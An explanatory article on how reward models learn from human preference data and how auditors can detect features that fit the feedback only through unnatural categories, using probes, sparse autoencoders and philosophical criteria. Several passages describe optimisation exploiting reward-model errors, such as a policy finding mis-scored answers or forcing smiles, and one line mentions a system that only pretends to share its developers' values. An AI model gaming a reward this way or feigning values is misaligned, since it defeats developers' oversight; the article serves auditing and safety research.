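# Detecting learned features that fit human feedback only through unnatural categories

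## How a reward model learns from feedback, and why the feedback leaves its categories open

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer written by a language model. Developers train it on people's judgements of which answers are better, then use its scores to train the language model. Reward scores can depend on a property that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal that was meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" style but tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned goblins or gremlins.

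A network can also learn a property that has no ordinary name, which is harder to recognise than a goblin. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally and that can affect its output. The feature's category is the set of inputs to which it responds. A category is unnatural if its members share little beyond what put them in it, so that knowing some members tells you little about the rest. Such a category can match every judgement in the training data and still give no reason to expect the right score on a new answer.

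### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference data, which consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each marked with the one a person preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected such data for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and drew on 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contain a good deal of disagreement even before training.

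The network starts as a pretrained language model, which takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its last layer, the unembedding matrix, turns an internal vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary. In the usual construction, described in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), developers take a model that already follows instructions and replace that matrix with a "scalar head", a single column of weights that produces one number. They keep the rest of the network, along with whatever it has already learned about text. In the common design described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model processes the prompt and the answer together, and the head computes the score from the internal vector at the last token.

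A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to preferences. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula comes from giving each answer a strength of e^r and assuming that answer a beats answer b with probability e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). Dividing top and bottom by e^r(a) gives the sigmoid of the difference r(a) − r(b). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88, or odds of a little over seven to one.

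Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices probable. For each pair the loss is

L = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the training procedure minimises its average over the data. Where the chosen answer already leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13. Where it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13. The pressure to widen the gap is one minus the probability that the model gives to the person's choice, so it is about 0.12 in the one case and 0.88 in the other. Training therefore works hardest on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

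This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, changes neither the loss nor the order of any prompt's answers. Comparing a score of 7 on one prompt with a score of 3 on another therefore has no guaranteed meaning, and the InstructGPT team had to fix a zero point by hand before using the scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds, from the classical theory of the formula, that comparisons determine the scores of a fixed set of items, up to a constant, only if they link those items to one another.

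In practice, the scores carry some information across prompts, even though the training loss does not require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled answers to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of reference answers to the same prompt. The subtraction does not change the order of answers within each prompt, but the selected answers became less helpful for all six open reward models in their main analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six models were trained on ratings of single answers, but helpfulness also fell for the three trained on pairwise preferences.

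Someone auditing a reward model can safely compare scores only between answers to the same prompt. If a feature responds to the prompt's topic and adds the same amount to the score of every answer to that prompt, that amount also cancels out of the loss, so the preference data don't push it up or down.

Some developers instead prompt a language model to compare two answers in words, which the textbook calls generative reward modelling. A model used this way may have no scalar head to analyze.

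### Why the ratings leave the category open

Many different groupings can fit the same feedback. Suppose answers come in 20 kinds and people have rated 12 of them as good or bad. A grouping of all 20 kinds into good and bad fits the feedback if it agrees with those 12 ratings. Each of the other 8 kinds can go either way, so 2^8 = 256 groupings fit every rating.

One of the 256 groupings is the intended category, the one that the people giving or commissioning the feedback wanted the model to learn. One grouping might count accurate answers as good throughout. Another might do the same for the 12 rated kinds but count inaccurate recipes as good and accurate letters of complaint as bad. Both fit the ratings equally well. For any single unrated kind, 128 of the groupings count it as good and 128 count it as bad, so a perfect fit to the ratings is no evidence about where it belongs.

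Rating one more kind of answer halves the number of groupings that fit, but there are very many kinds. Twenty yes-or-no properties, such as whether an answer is long, is polite or contains a list, divide answers into 1,048,576 kinds. Real feedback is also weaker than the ratings in the example. A comparison records which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. When people disagree in about a quarter of cases, a grouping that contradicts some of the data may still be an acceptable fit.

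Because the feedback fits many groupings, the one a neural network learns depends on the network's starting point and training procedure. Evidence of this predates modern reward models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) took five copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining (the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights), and trained each copy further 20 separate times with different seeds. The resulting models varied substantially in how far they relied on particular shortcuts, which are features that predict the labels in training but are not the intended ones. A shortcut may still be a natural feature, such as the length of an answer.

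*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found the same problem in reward models. Its 25 models reached similar accuracy on comparisons like those in their training data but diverged on new kinds of data. When two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Held-out comparisons from the same source mostly test the kinds of answer that people have already rated, so models can pass the same test and still disagree about other kinds.

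More recent work shows that the choice of base model has a lasting effect on a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For a prompt requesting the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical data and settings, and scored every token in the vocabulary at intervals during training. They tracked words about relationships ("friends", "family") and words about individual achievement ("success", "freedom"). The difference between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed early, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the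 way through training on some 77,000 preferences. The Llama and Gemma models became close only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both.

These results concern one-word answers and themes that human coders had already sorted into word lists. They are good evidence that the starting point fills in what the preferences leave open, but they don't show that it does so with unnatural categories, since love and freedom are very recognisable themes. Because the preferences don't fully determine what a network learns, it could learn an unnatural category, but accuracy on familiar comparisons cannot show whether it has.

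The unrated kinds of answer matter more because the reward model may later score them. Developers train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This training in effect searches for high-scoring answers, and it can lead to ones unlike any that people have compared. A mistaken category that did no harm on the preference data can then determine what the language model learns to write.

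### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

Since scores on familiar answers are compatible with many categories, researchers also look inside the network. At each layer the network holds a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a vector h. A common working assumption is that features correspond to directions in this space, so that

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. If one direction stands for politeness, a very polite answer has a large coefficient on it.

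However, n may be larger than the number of dimensions. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) describes this phenomenon, superposition, as the near-orthogonal representation of several features, which lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. It works when each feature is rare. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero recovers the right answer. If two are present at equal strength, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identifies the pair. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel to zero. In such a network a single neuron usually responds to a mixture of features, so reading neurons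 one at a time will make the network's categories look more jumbled than they are.

A linear probe tests whether a particular property can be read from the activations. It is a linear classifier,

p = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. To look for apologies, one would collect several hundred answers with an apology and several hundred without, run them through the reward model, fit the probe to the activations, and see how well it sorts answers it has not met. Marks and colleagues trained probes of a related kind to estimate the feedback implicit in a language model's activations, with linear regression for a graded signal and logistic regression for a yes-or-no one.

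A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the reward may not use it. The probe also learns from labels, so the counting argument applies to it too. If every apology in the examples is also long, a length detector will fit the labels as well as an apology detector. Marks and colleagues accept that a few contrasting examples may differ in irrelevant ways, but argue that over a large and varied enough dataset only the intended contrast should fit. How far that holds depends on how varied the examples are. Probes are also limited as a way to find unnatural categories, because someone has to name the property first, and an unnatural category may have no name.

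A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit is a latent. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the method to reward models, and its equations, for a single activation vector, are

encoder: z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

decoder: ĥ = W_d z + b_d

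loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_k|).

The encoder turns the activation h into a list z of latent strengths, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder computes an approximation ĥ by adding up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents, and λ sets the balance between them.

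Suppose one dictionary holds exactly the three arrows and another holds four arrows pointing right, left, up and down. Both can rebuild any of the three features without error. The first needs only one latent at strength 1 for each feature, for a penalty of λ. The second needs two latents for a slanting arrow, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Training on many activations with this penalty therefore pushes the dictionary towards directions that occur on their own.

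Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, enforce sparsity by keeping only the K largest latents for each input instead of using a penalty. Their dictionary has 16 latents for every dimension of the activations, and K is 3 for every 64 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that makes 65,536 latents, of which at most 192 are active at a time. They built the encoder into a reward model so that the score is a weighted sum of latents, and had GPT-4o describe individual latents from the texts that activated them. Latent 58,353, which raises the score, received the label "Calculations and programming". The texts that activated it include the end of a worked calculation with the boxed answer 247, and a sentence recommending a programming approach because it makes code reusable.

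Those texts may belong to one coherent category of technical writing, or the label may loosely cover a mixed collection. A handful of examples is not enough to determine which, and the autoencoder's loss does not help because it measures only reconstruction and sparsity. A latent may also not correspond to any feature of the reward model, since the dictionary depends partly on choices such as its size. Marks and colleagues considered latents more likely to be real when two autoencoders of different sizes learned similar ones.

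### The order of work

An auditor looking for unnatural categories should first define what counts as one, because without a criterion almost any odd-looking latent can pass for a discovery. The auditor can then look for candidates in the preference data and the scores, which requires no access to the network's interior, or in the activations, where a category without a name is more likely to show up. Most candidates will have little effect on the reward. To weed these out, the auditor changes the property in the answer, or removes the corresponding direction from the activations, and measures how far the score moves. Testing whether a category stays coherent on answers that weren't used to find it takes more work, so it is worth doing mainly for the candidates that remain. The auditor also has to run the whole procedure on a reward model whose features are already known, to learn how often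 the procedure misses a real feature and how often it reports one that isn't there.

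## Deciding what counts as an unnatural category

To apply the definition of an unnatural category, an auditor has to decide which shared properties count and how much sharing is enough. To help make the definition exact, the auditor can ask whether a pattern seen in some members continues in new ones, how much membership reveals about a member's other properties, or how long a description the category needs. These three criteria often agree, but a category can pass one and fail another.

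### Projection to new cases

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem in the mid-twentieth century with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

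Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances give some reason to expect it in new ones, as is true of "green" but not "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that learning by induction requires distinguishing the two sorts of predicate. Without that distinction, a method that can project any regularity will always project the grue-like ones too, according to the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry*.

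A reward model could learn a category like grue that depends on topic instead of date. Suppose raters have compared only answers about cooking and travel, and have always preferred the accurate one. The category "accurate if it is about cooking or travel, and flattering if it is about anything else" fits all their choices.

The form of a definition cannot show which predicates are projectible, so the date in grue's definition is not a reason to suspect it. *What is the New Riddle of Induction?* explains Goodman's argument for this, which uses a second invented word. A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen", and green would then be the predicate whose definition mentions a date.

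Goodman favoured "green" over "grue" because people have successfully used "green" in predictions many times and "grue" hardly ever. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, appealed instead to what he called an innate flair for natural kinds, meaning groupings that reflect structure in the world. In a passage reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he argues that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without a built-in standard of similarity, it would treat everything as equally alike and could never form a habit. By the human standard, two green emeralds are alike, but a green one and a blue one are not. Quine thought that natural selection had shaped this standard, because creatures that generalised badly tended to die before they reproduced. Natural selection did not shape reward models. A reward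 model may pick up some of the human standard from pretraining on human text, but an auditor can't assume that it has picked up all of it.

Quine applied the same idea to a puzzle about ravens. A black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf ought to support it too, which seems absurd. Quine concluded that the negation of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. This matters for features that raise the score at one end and lower it at the other. Answers that contain an apology have a lot in common, but answers without one include proofs, poems and insults. An auditor who finds a coherent set of answers at the top of a feature's range still has to examine the bottom.

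An auditor applies this criterion by collecting people's judgements on new kinds of answer and checking whether the category still matches them. A grue-like category will pass until the new answers include a topic where it fails to match the raters' judgements, so the check is less reliable with a narrower range of topics. Answer length might pass on every topic if people everywhere like long answers.

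### Prediction of further properties

Zack Davis, a programmer who writes about the philosophy of language, judges a category by how accurately you can predict an object's other properties from knowing its category. He measures accuracy by expected squared error. The best guess for any member of a category is then the category's average, and the error is the squared distance between each object and its category's average, averaged over all the objects.

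Suppose we score four answers from 0 to 10 on how formal and how technical they are, and get the points (1,1), (1,2), (9,8) and (9,9). Grouping neighbours pairs the first two points and the last two.

- The averages are (1, 1.5) and (9, 8.5). Every point lies 0.5 from its group's average, so the mean squared error is 0.5² = 0.25.

Now group (1,1) with (9,9), and (1,2) with (9,8).

- Both averages are (5,5). The squared error is 4² + 4² = 32 for each point in one group and 4² + 3² = 25 for each point in the other, so the mean is 28.5.

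The average of all four answers is also (5,5), so someone who knew nothing about the grouping would make the same guess, with the same error of 28.5. Knowing which crossed group an answer belongs to therefore doesn't help in guessing how formal or technical it is. Both groupings give one bit of information, because each narrows four answers down to two, so counting bits would not distinguish them.

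Davis's program for such comparisons, *calculations for "Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception"* (zackmdavis, 2021), includes an example with the whole numbers from 1 to 8, all equally likely. Guessing the number without information gives an expected squared error of 5.25. Learning whether it is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, but learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25.

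A longer example uses a factory that sorts "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and contain vanadium, from "rubes", which are red cubes and don't. Blueness and egg-likeness each run from 0 to 7, and vanadium counts as 1 or 0. The error is 13.63 before sorting and 1.38 once each object has its proper label, with a small third class for oddities. Davis then stretched the blegg category along a crooked path through the space of possible objects, so that it included some rubes. The error with these crooked boundaries was 4.12, so they still removed about 70% of the original error, compared with 90% for the compact categories, which shows that naturalness is a matter of degree.

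Davis also asks why anyone would choose the worse categories. In his story, the programmer has a stake in the supplier, who gets $2 for every object labelled a blegg and $1 for every rube. When the supplier's revenue in cents is subtracted from the squared error, the worse categories have the lower total, at −151.57 against −142.62. A reward model is in a comparable position. Its training loss measures only how well it matches people's choices, so no term in the loss favours a category for predicting anything else about an answer.

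For the same reason, an auditor has to exclude the property used to pick out the category. If the feedback counts as one of the shared properties, any category that fits the feedback gets credit for it. Davis compares this to a "Vice President" with the pay and duties of a menial job, whose title predicts what is on the business card and little more. The auditor should also compare groupings with the same number of groups, because splitting a group can lower the squared error but never raise it. With each of the four answers in its own group, the error would be zero.

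By this criterion, answer length is a natural category because longer answers also tend to have more paragraphs, examples and qualifications. Having an even number of words is unnatural, since it predicts almost nothing else about the answer.

### Description length

Another way to judge a category is to count the clauses and exceptions needed to state it. For example, "accurate" takes one clause, while "accurate, or an inaccurate recipe, but not an accurate letter of complaint" takes three.

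One can measure the difference in bits, using the 20 yes-or-no properties from the earlier example. There are 40 possible rules that require or forbid a single property, so stating one takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Each exception must identify one of the 1,048,576 kinds of answer, which takes 20 bits. A one-property rule with ten exceptions therefore takes about 205 bits, while an arbitrary verdict on every kind takes 1,048,576 bits.

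A category with a short description is unlikely to fit the feedback by chance, because there are few short descriptions. Fewer than 2³¹ descriptions are 30 bits long or less. If a category has nothing to do with the feedback and matches each yes-or-no rating with probability one half, it has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of matching 100 independent ratings. The chance that any of those short descriptions does so is then below 2³¹ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁹. If descriptions can be 205 bits long, there are so many possible categories that a vast number of them will match all 100 ratings by luck. Requiring a short description does not rule out answer length, however, which fits because people's choices are related to it.

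The category "has an even number of words" is very short to state but almost useless for predicting anything else, so it counts as natural by description length and unnatural by squared error. Squared error is closer to the definition of an unnatural category used here. A growing list of exceptions is still a useful warning sign, and an auditor can notice it without measuring any other properties.

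Description length also depends on the language. Someone whose basic colour words are grue and bleen needs extra words to describe green. *The New Riddle of Induction*, an essay on Goodman's puzzle, argues that a reasoner can have more confidence in a neutral perspective on colour but can't be certain that their own perspective is the neutral one. A general result in the mathematics of description length is that switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translation manual. But for a category that takes only a few dozen bits to state, the manual may be longer than the description.

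Description length is hard to use in practice when the category comes from a network. Each latent is a single entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so a latent that responds to an arbitrary mixture of texts has as short a description there as one that responds to apologies. An auditor therefore has to describe the category in an outside vocabulary, such as plain English or a fixed list of annotated properties.

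### Why the choice of properties matters

Prediction similarly depends on which scores are included and how they are weighted. Suppose each of the four answers also has a humour score, which is 0 for (1,1) and (9,9) and 12 for (1,2) and (9,8). Neighbours now differ by 12 on humour, and each lies 6 from its group's average, so the mean squared error for grouping neighbours rises from 0.25 to 36.25. The answers within each crossed group have the same humour score, so the error for the crossed grouping stays at 28.5, making it the more natural of the two. If the auditor gives squared differences in humour half the weight of the others, the error for grouping neighbours falls to 18.25, and that grouping is again the more natural one.

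Davis uses dolphins as an everyday example. Dolphins belong with fish on properties such as body shape, fins and habitat, but with other mammals on properties such as lungs, warm blood and milk. Both groupings are natural for their own set of properties, and someone designing a net might reasonably use a different one from someone studying reproduction.

Counting every property equally does not avoid the choice, because it makes a swan exactly as similar to a duckling as to another swan. This is the "ugly duckling theorem" of the physicist Satosi Watanabe. If every possible grouping of two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, counts as a property, there are 2³ = 8 properties, including the empty grouping. A and B share two of them, {A,B} and {A,B,D}, and A and D also share two, {A,D} and {A,B,D}. With n distinct objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties and differ on 2ⁿ⁻¹.

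The theorem applies directly to squared error. If every pair of objects is the same distance apart, the error of a grouping depends only on the sizes of its groups, so no grouping is more natural than another with the same group sizes. Calling a category unnatural therefore requires deciding to count some properties more than others.

Choosing the properties and weights doesn't make the verdict arbitrary, because the data then determine which categories predict well. The choice should follow from what the category is for. For a reward model, the relevant properties include whether an answer is correct, whether it does what the prompt asked and whether it could cause harm. The auditor should write down the properties and weights before looking at any candidates, because adding one property afterwards can reverse the verdict on almost any of them, as humour did for the four answers.

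### Natural categories and intended ones

Whether a category is natural and whether anyone wanted the model to learn it are separate questions. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural** | The answer is in the same language as the prompt | The answer is long |
| **Unnatural** | The answer would help someone poison another person | The answer is accurate, or is an inaccurate recipe, but is not an accurate letter of complaint |

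Answers that would help a poisoner might concern garden plants, heart medicine, pest control or the plot of a detective story. They share little apart from the danger, and some harmless answers about safe doses closely resemble them. A developer would still want the reward model to give the dangerous answers low scores.

Poison is the main example in *Unnatural Categories* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. It is hard to tell from the substances alone why hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are poisons but carrots and water are not. The poisons share an effect on the human body, but people still have to decide which effects count as fatal. Yudkowsky imagines one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call only the second one fatal because they care more about the brain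 than about a kidney.

Yudkowsky defines an unnatural category as one whose boundary depends sensitively on someone's values. A category can also be unnatural because its members have little else in common, and poison is unnatural in both senses. The arbitrary mixture of recipes and letters in the table is unnatural only in the second sense, since it reflects nobody's values. Whether members have much in common depends on which properties count. Fatal poisons are alike in their effects on human health but vary widely in their chemistry.

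When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories*, reopened discussion of the essay, the commenter torekp objected to dividing categories into natural and unnatural. Torekp argued that if a natural category is one every rational being would have to use, then probably none is natural, but if it is one any such being could recognise in principle, then all are. The objection is a good reason to report a degree of naturalness together with the properties used to measure it.

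Finding an unnatural feature in a reward model is therefore not enough to show that the feature is wrong. Removing it might remove the model's only representation of something that people care about. To find out, an auditor can take new answers that the feature clearly classifies and ask people to judge them. Toxicologists and safety staff can sort new answers into dangerous and harmless, and a feature that matched the intended category would mostly fit their judgments. The mixture of recipes and letters would fit the raters' judgments only to the extent that it overlaps with accuracy.

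Noisy labels are a different problem, because the fault is in the data. A rater may click the wrong button, or two raters may disagree about a close case. Collecting more ratings of the same pairs helps with this. If raters pick the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority of three will be right 89.6% of the time. But repeated ratings don't help with an open category. In the earlier example, 256 groupings would still fit after the same 12 kinds of answer had been rated a hundred times. Noise can still lead to an unnatural category if the network memorises individual mistakes as exceptions.

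A shortcut can be natural or unnatural. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* retells a well-known story of a natural one, though it cautions that the story may not be true. Researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified 100 more photographs without a mistake, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Cloudy weather would do well on all three criteria, since it is easy to state and goes with soft shadows and dull colours in both old and new photographs, so an audit that looked only for unnatural categories would have missed it.

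### The dispute over a smile classifier

One of the earliest arguments about learned categories concerned a proposal much like a modern reward model. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build what these machines had learned into more capable machines as basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce the capable machines' behaviour.

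Yudkowsky objected that a sufficiently powerful machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, which would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a human one. People can easily tell the two apart. Hibbard's proposal also drew on voices and bodies, and in 2004 he added that expressions of human agreement should help to define happiness. Together these signals give a classifier much more information than the shape of a mouth.

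Yudkowsky answered with an example in which the training data label three smiles as positive and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. The machine later encounters molecular smiley faces. A classification that counts them as smiles and one that doesn't would both fit all the training data. The machine will adopt one or the other depending on how it generalises, but the correct choice depends on what people want. Yudkowsky argued that the difference seems obvious to Hibbard because Hibbard uses his own values when he rejects the molecular faces. A person sorting works of art might say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, even though her smile is made of paint.

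A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. No feasible set of examples could exclude all the wrong divisions, so a learner must rely heavily on its own bias toward some categories over others.

Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect smile detector would not be enough. A powerful machine could satisfy it by forcing human faces into permanent smiles. This failure differs from misclassifying molecular faces because the machine would have learned exactly what a smile is. The mistake would be using smiles to stand for happiness.

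The success of deep learning has since strengthened Hibbard's side. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of training a neural network to play chess by showing it winning and losing games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by learning from games against itself, although it also searched ahead. Grace (2022) makes a similar argument about human values in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single component, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could ruin the result. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but a network trained on many photographs almost never does. She thinks a machine that learned her values as well as networks learn faces might carry them out better than she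 does.

Grace's argument allows the learned category to be imperfect. People's values differ, and one person's values might develop in several directions after reflection, so some difference between the machine's values and any person's is tolerable. More data would also reduce that difference. She accepts that her argument would fail for a system that only pretended to have the values its developers wanted.

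Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that generating an ordinary face is a different task from scoring faces. A face generator produces examples like those in its training data, whereas a machine built to get a high score searches for whatever the scorer rates highest, which may be unlike anything in the data. For example, suppose a scorer judges 99.9% of answers correctly but gives the remaining 0.1% the highest possible score. An answer drawn at random has only a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, but the highest-scoring answer out of 1,000 random draws has a 63% chance, because 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

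Grace's supporters have a reasonable answer to this as well. Developers don't have to search for the highest score at any cost, and they usually penalise a language model for drifting from its original behaviour. The standard penalty is β times the average of log(new probability / original probability), where β sets its strength. If training reached its optimum, the model would write each answer with a probability proportional to

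(original probability) × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward score. An answer that was originally a million times rarer than another would become equally common if its score were higher by 13.8β. With a large β, the language model therefore stays close to ordinary text, where the learned category may be very accurate. With a small β, a modest error in the score can outweigh an enormous difference in how natural the answer looked to the original model.

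The evidence from faces gives good reason to think that networks can learn which ordinary cases belong to a complicated human category. The reply about extremes still matters more for reward models, because developers use the scores to select answers. A category that is coherent among the answers in the preference data may include unrelated answers at the highest scores. An auditor should therefore judge it both on the answers that people compared and on answers written by the language model trained against the reward model.

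## Finding candidates from preference data and reward scores

An auditor who can't see inside a reward model can still look for candidate features in the preference data or in the scores. Even before anyone trains a model on the data, an auditor can search it for properties of answers that correlate with people's choices. However, a property that predicts people's choices may have no effect on a particular reward model. Scores come from the reward model itself, but an auditor can't tell from a single score which property produced it.

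### Searching the preference data

The simplest approach is to list some properties and measure how each one relates to people's choices or the reward model's scores. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo label 160,800 pairs of dialogues for 19 properties, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and then regressed a reward model's scores on the labels. Harmlessness was associated with a score 2.09 points higher, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. Because the properties are chosen in advance, this approach can't test for categories that nobody has thought of.

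In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead use a sparse autoencoder to draw the list from the data. They convert each answer into an embedding, a vector that summarises its text, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 latents, of which about four are active for each pair. Each latent therefore represents a way two answers can differ, such as in whether they use emojis. The embeddings come from a general-purpose OpenAI model, so the procedure needs no reward model.

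GPT-5 then reads five pairs on which a latent is strong and writes a short description of the difference. A smaller model reads 300 other pairs on which the latent is active and records which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep the latent only if these records correlate significantly with its actual values. Finally, they estimate the latent's effect on people's choices with the formula

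P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the latent's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. This gives the change in an answer's chance of winning when it has the feature and its length stays the same.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. When one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. A flippant joke helps an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurts it in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic.

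Real feedback can fit more than one category. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The annotators' choices therefore fit both "brings up sustainability where it doesn't belong" and "mentions sustainability". A reward model that learned the second category would give a low score to a good answer about recycling.

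The first two steps use no human choices, so they can also show which preferences a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, people's choices cannot reveal a preference between secular and traditional values. An auditor should note the properties missing from the list of latents, because the feedback does not constrain what the reward model learns about them.

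The sparse features predict people's choices moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.672 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1). A reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. Averaged over the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. This suggests that about a fifth of the reward model's improvement was already missing from the embeddings. The rest of the shortfall comes from compressing the embeddings into a few latents. Either part of the shortfall could include an unnatural category, but it could also include many ordinary distinctions.

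The method needs little compute. Checking the descriptions for one dataset takes at most 32 × 300 = 9,600 judgements by a small language model, plus one embedding per answer. Its main weakness is that it finds correlations in the data, which a reward model may or may not learn. For refusals, at least, the researchers showed that the correlation affects the reward model. They trained reward models on the LMArena data before and after reversing the choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

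An auditor can also write candidates as code. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives GPT-4o batches of 40 examples without their labels and prompts it for up to five surface patterns per batch, each with a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and the pipeline merges near-duplicates. It then runs the remaining patterns on the whole dataset and keeps those that have a statistically significant association with chosen or rejected answers, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, if the association appears again in a held-out 30% of the data.

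The odds ratio is the odds of an outcome when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. Ravuru and Srivastava ran these steps on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the right answers. In its Focus subset, 82% of answers longer than 300 words were on the rejected side, so their odds of rejection were 0.82 / 0.18 ≈ 4.6. The odds ratio was 6.39, so the odds for shorter answers were 4.6 / 6.39 ≈ 0.71, or about 42% on the rejected side. The table lists some of the patterns that survived.

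| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Math | Mismatched parentheses | Chosen | 3.34 |
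| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Chosen | 3.60 |

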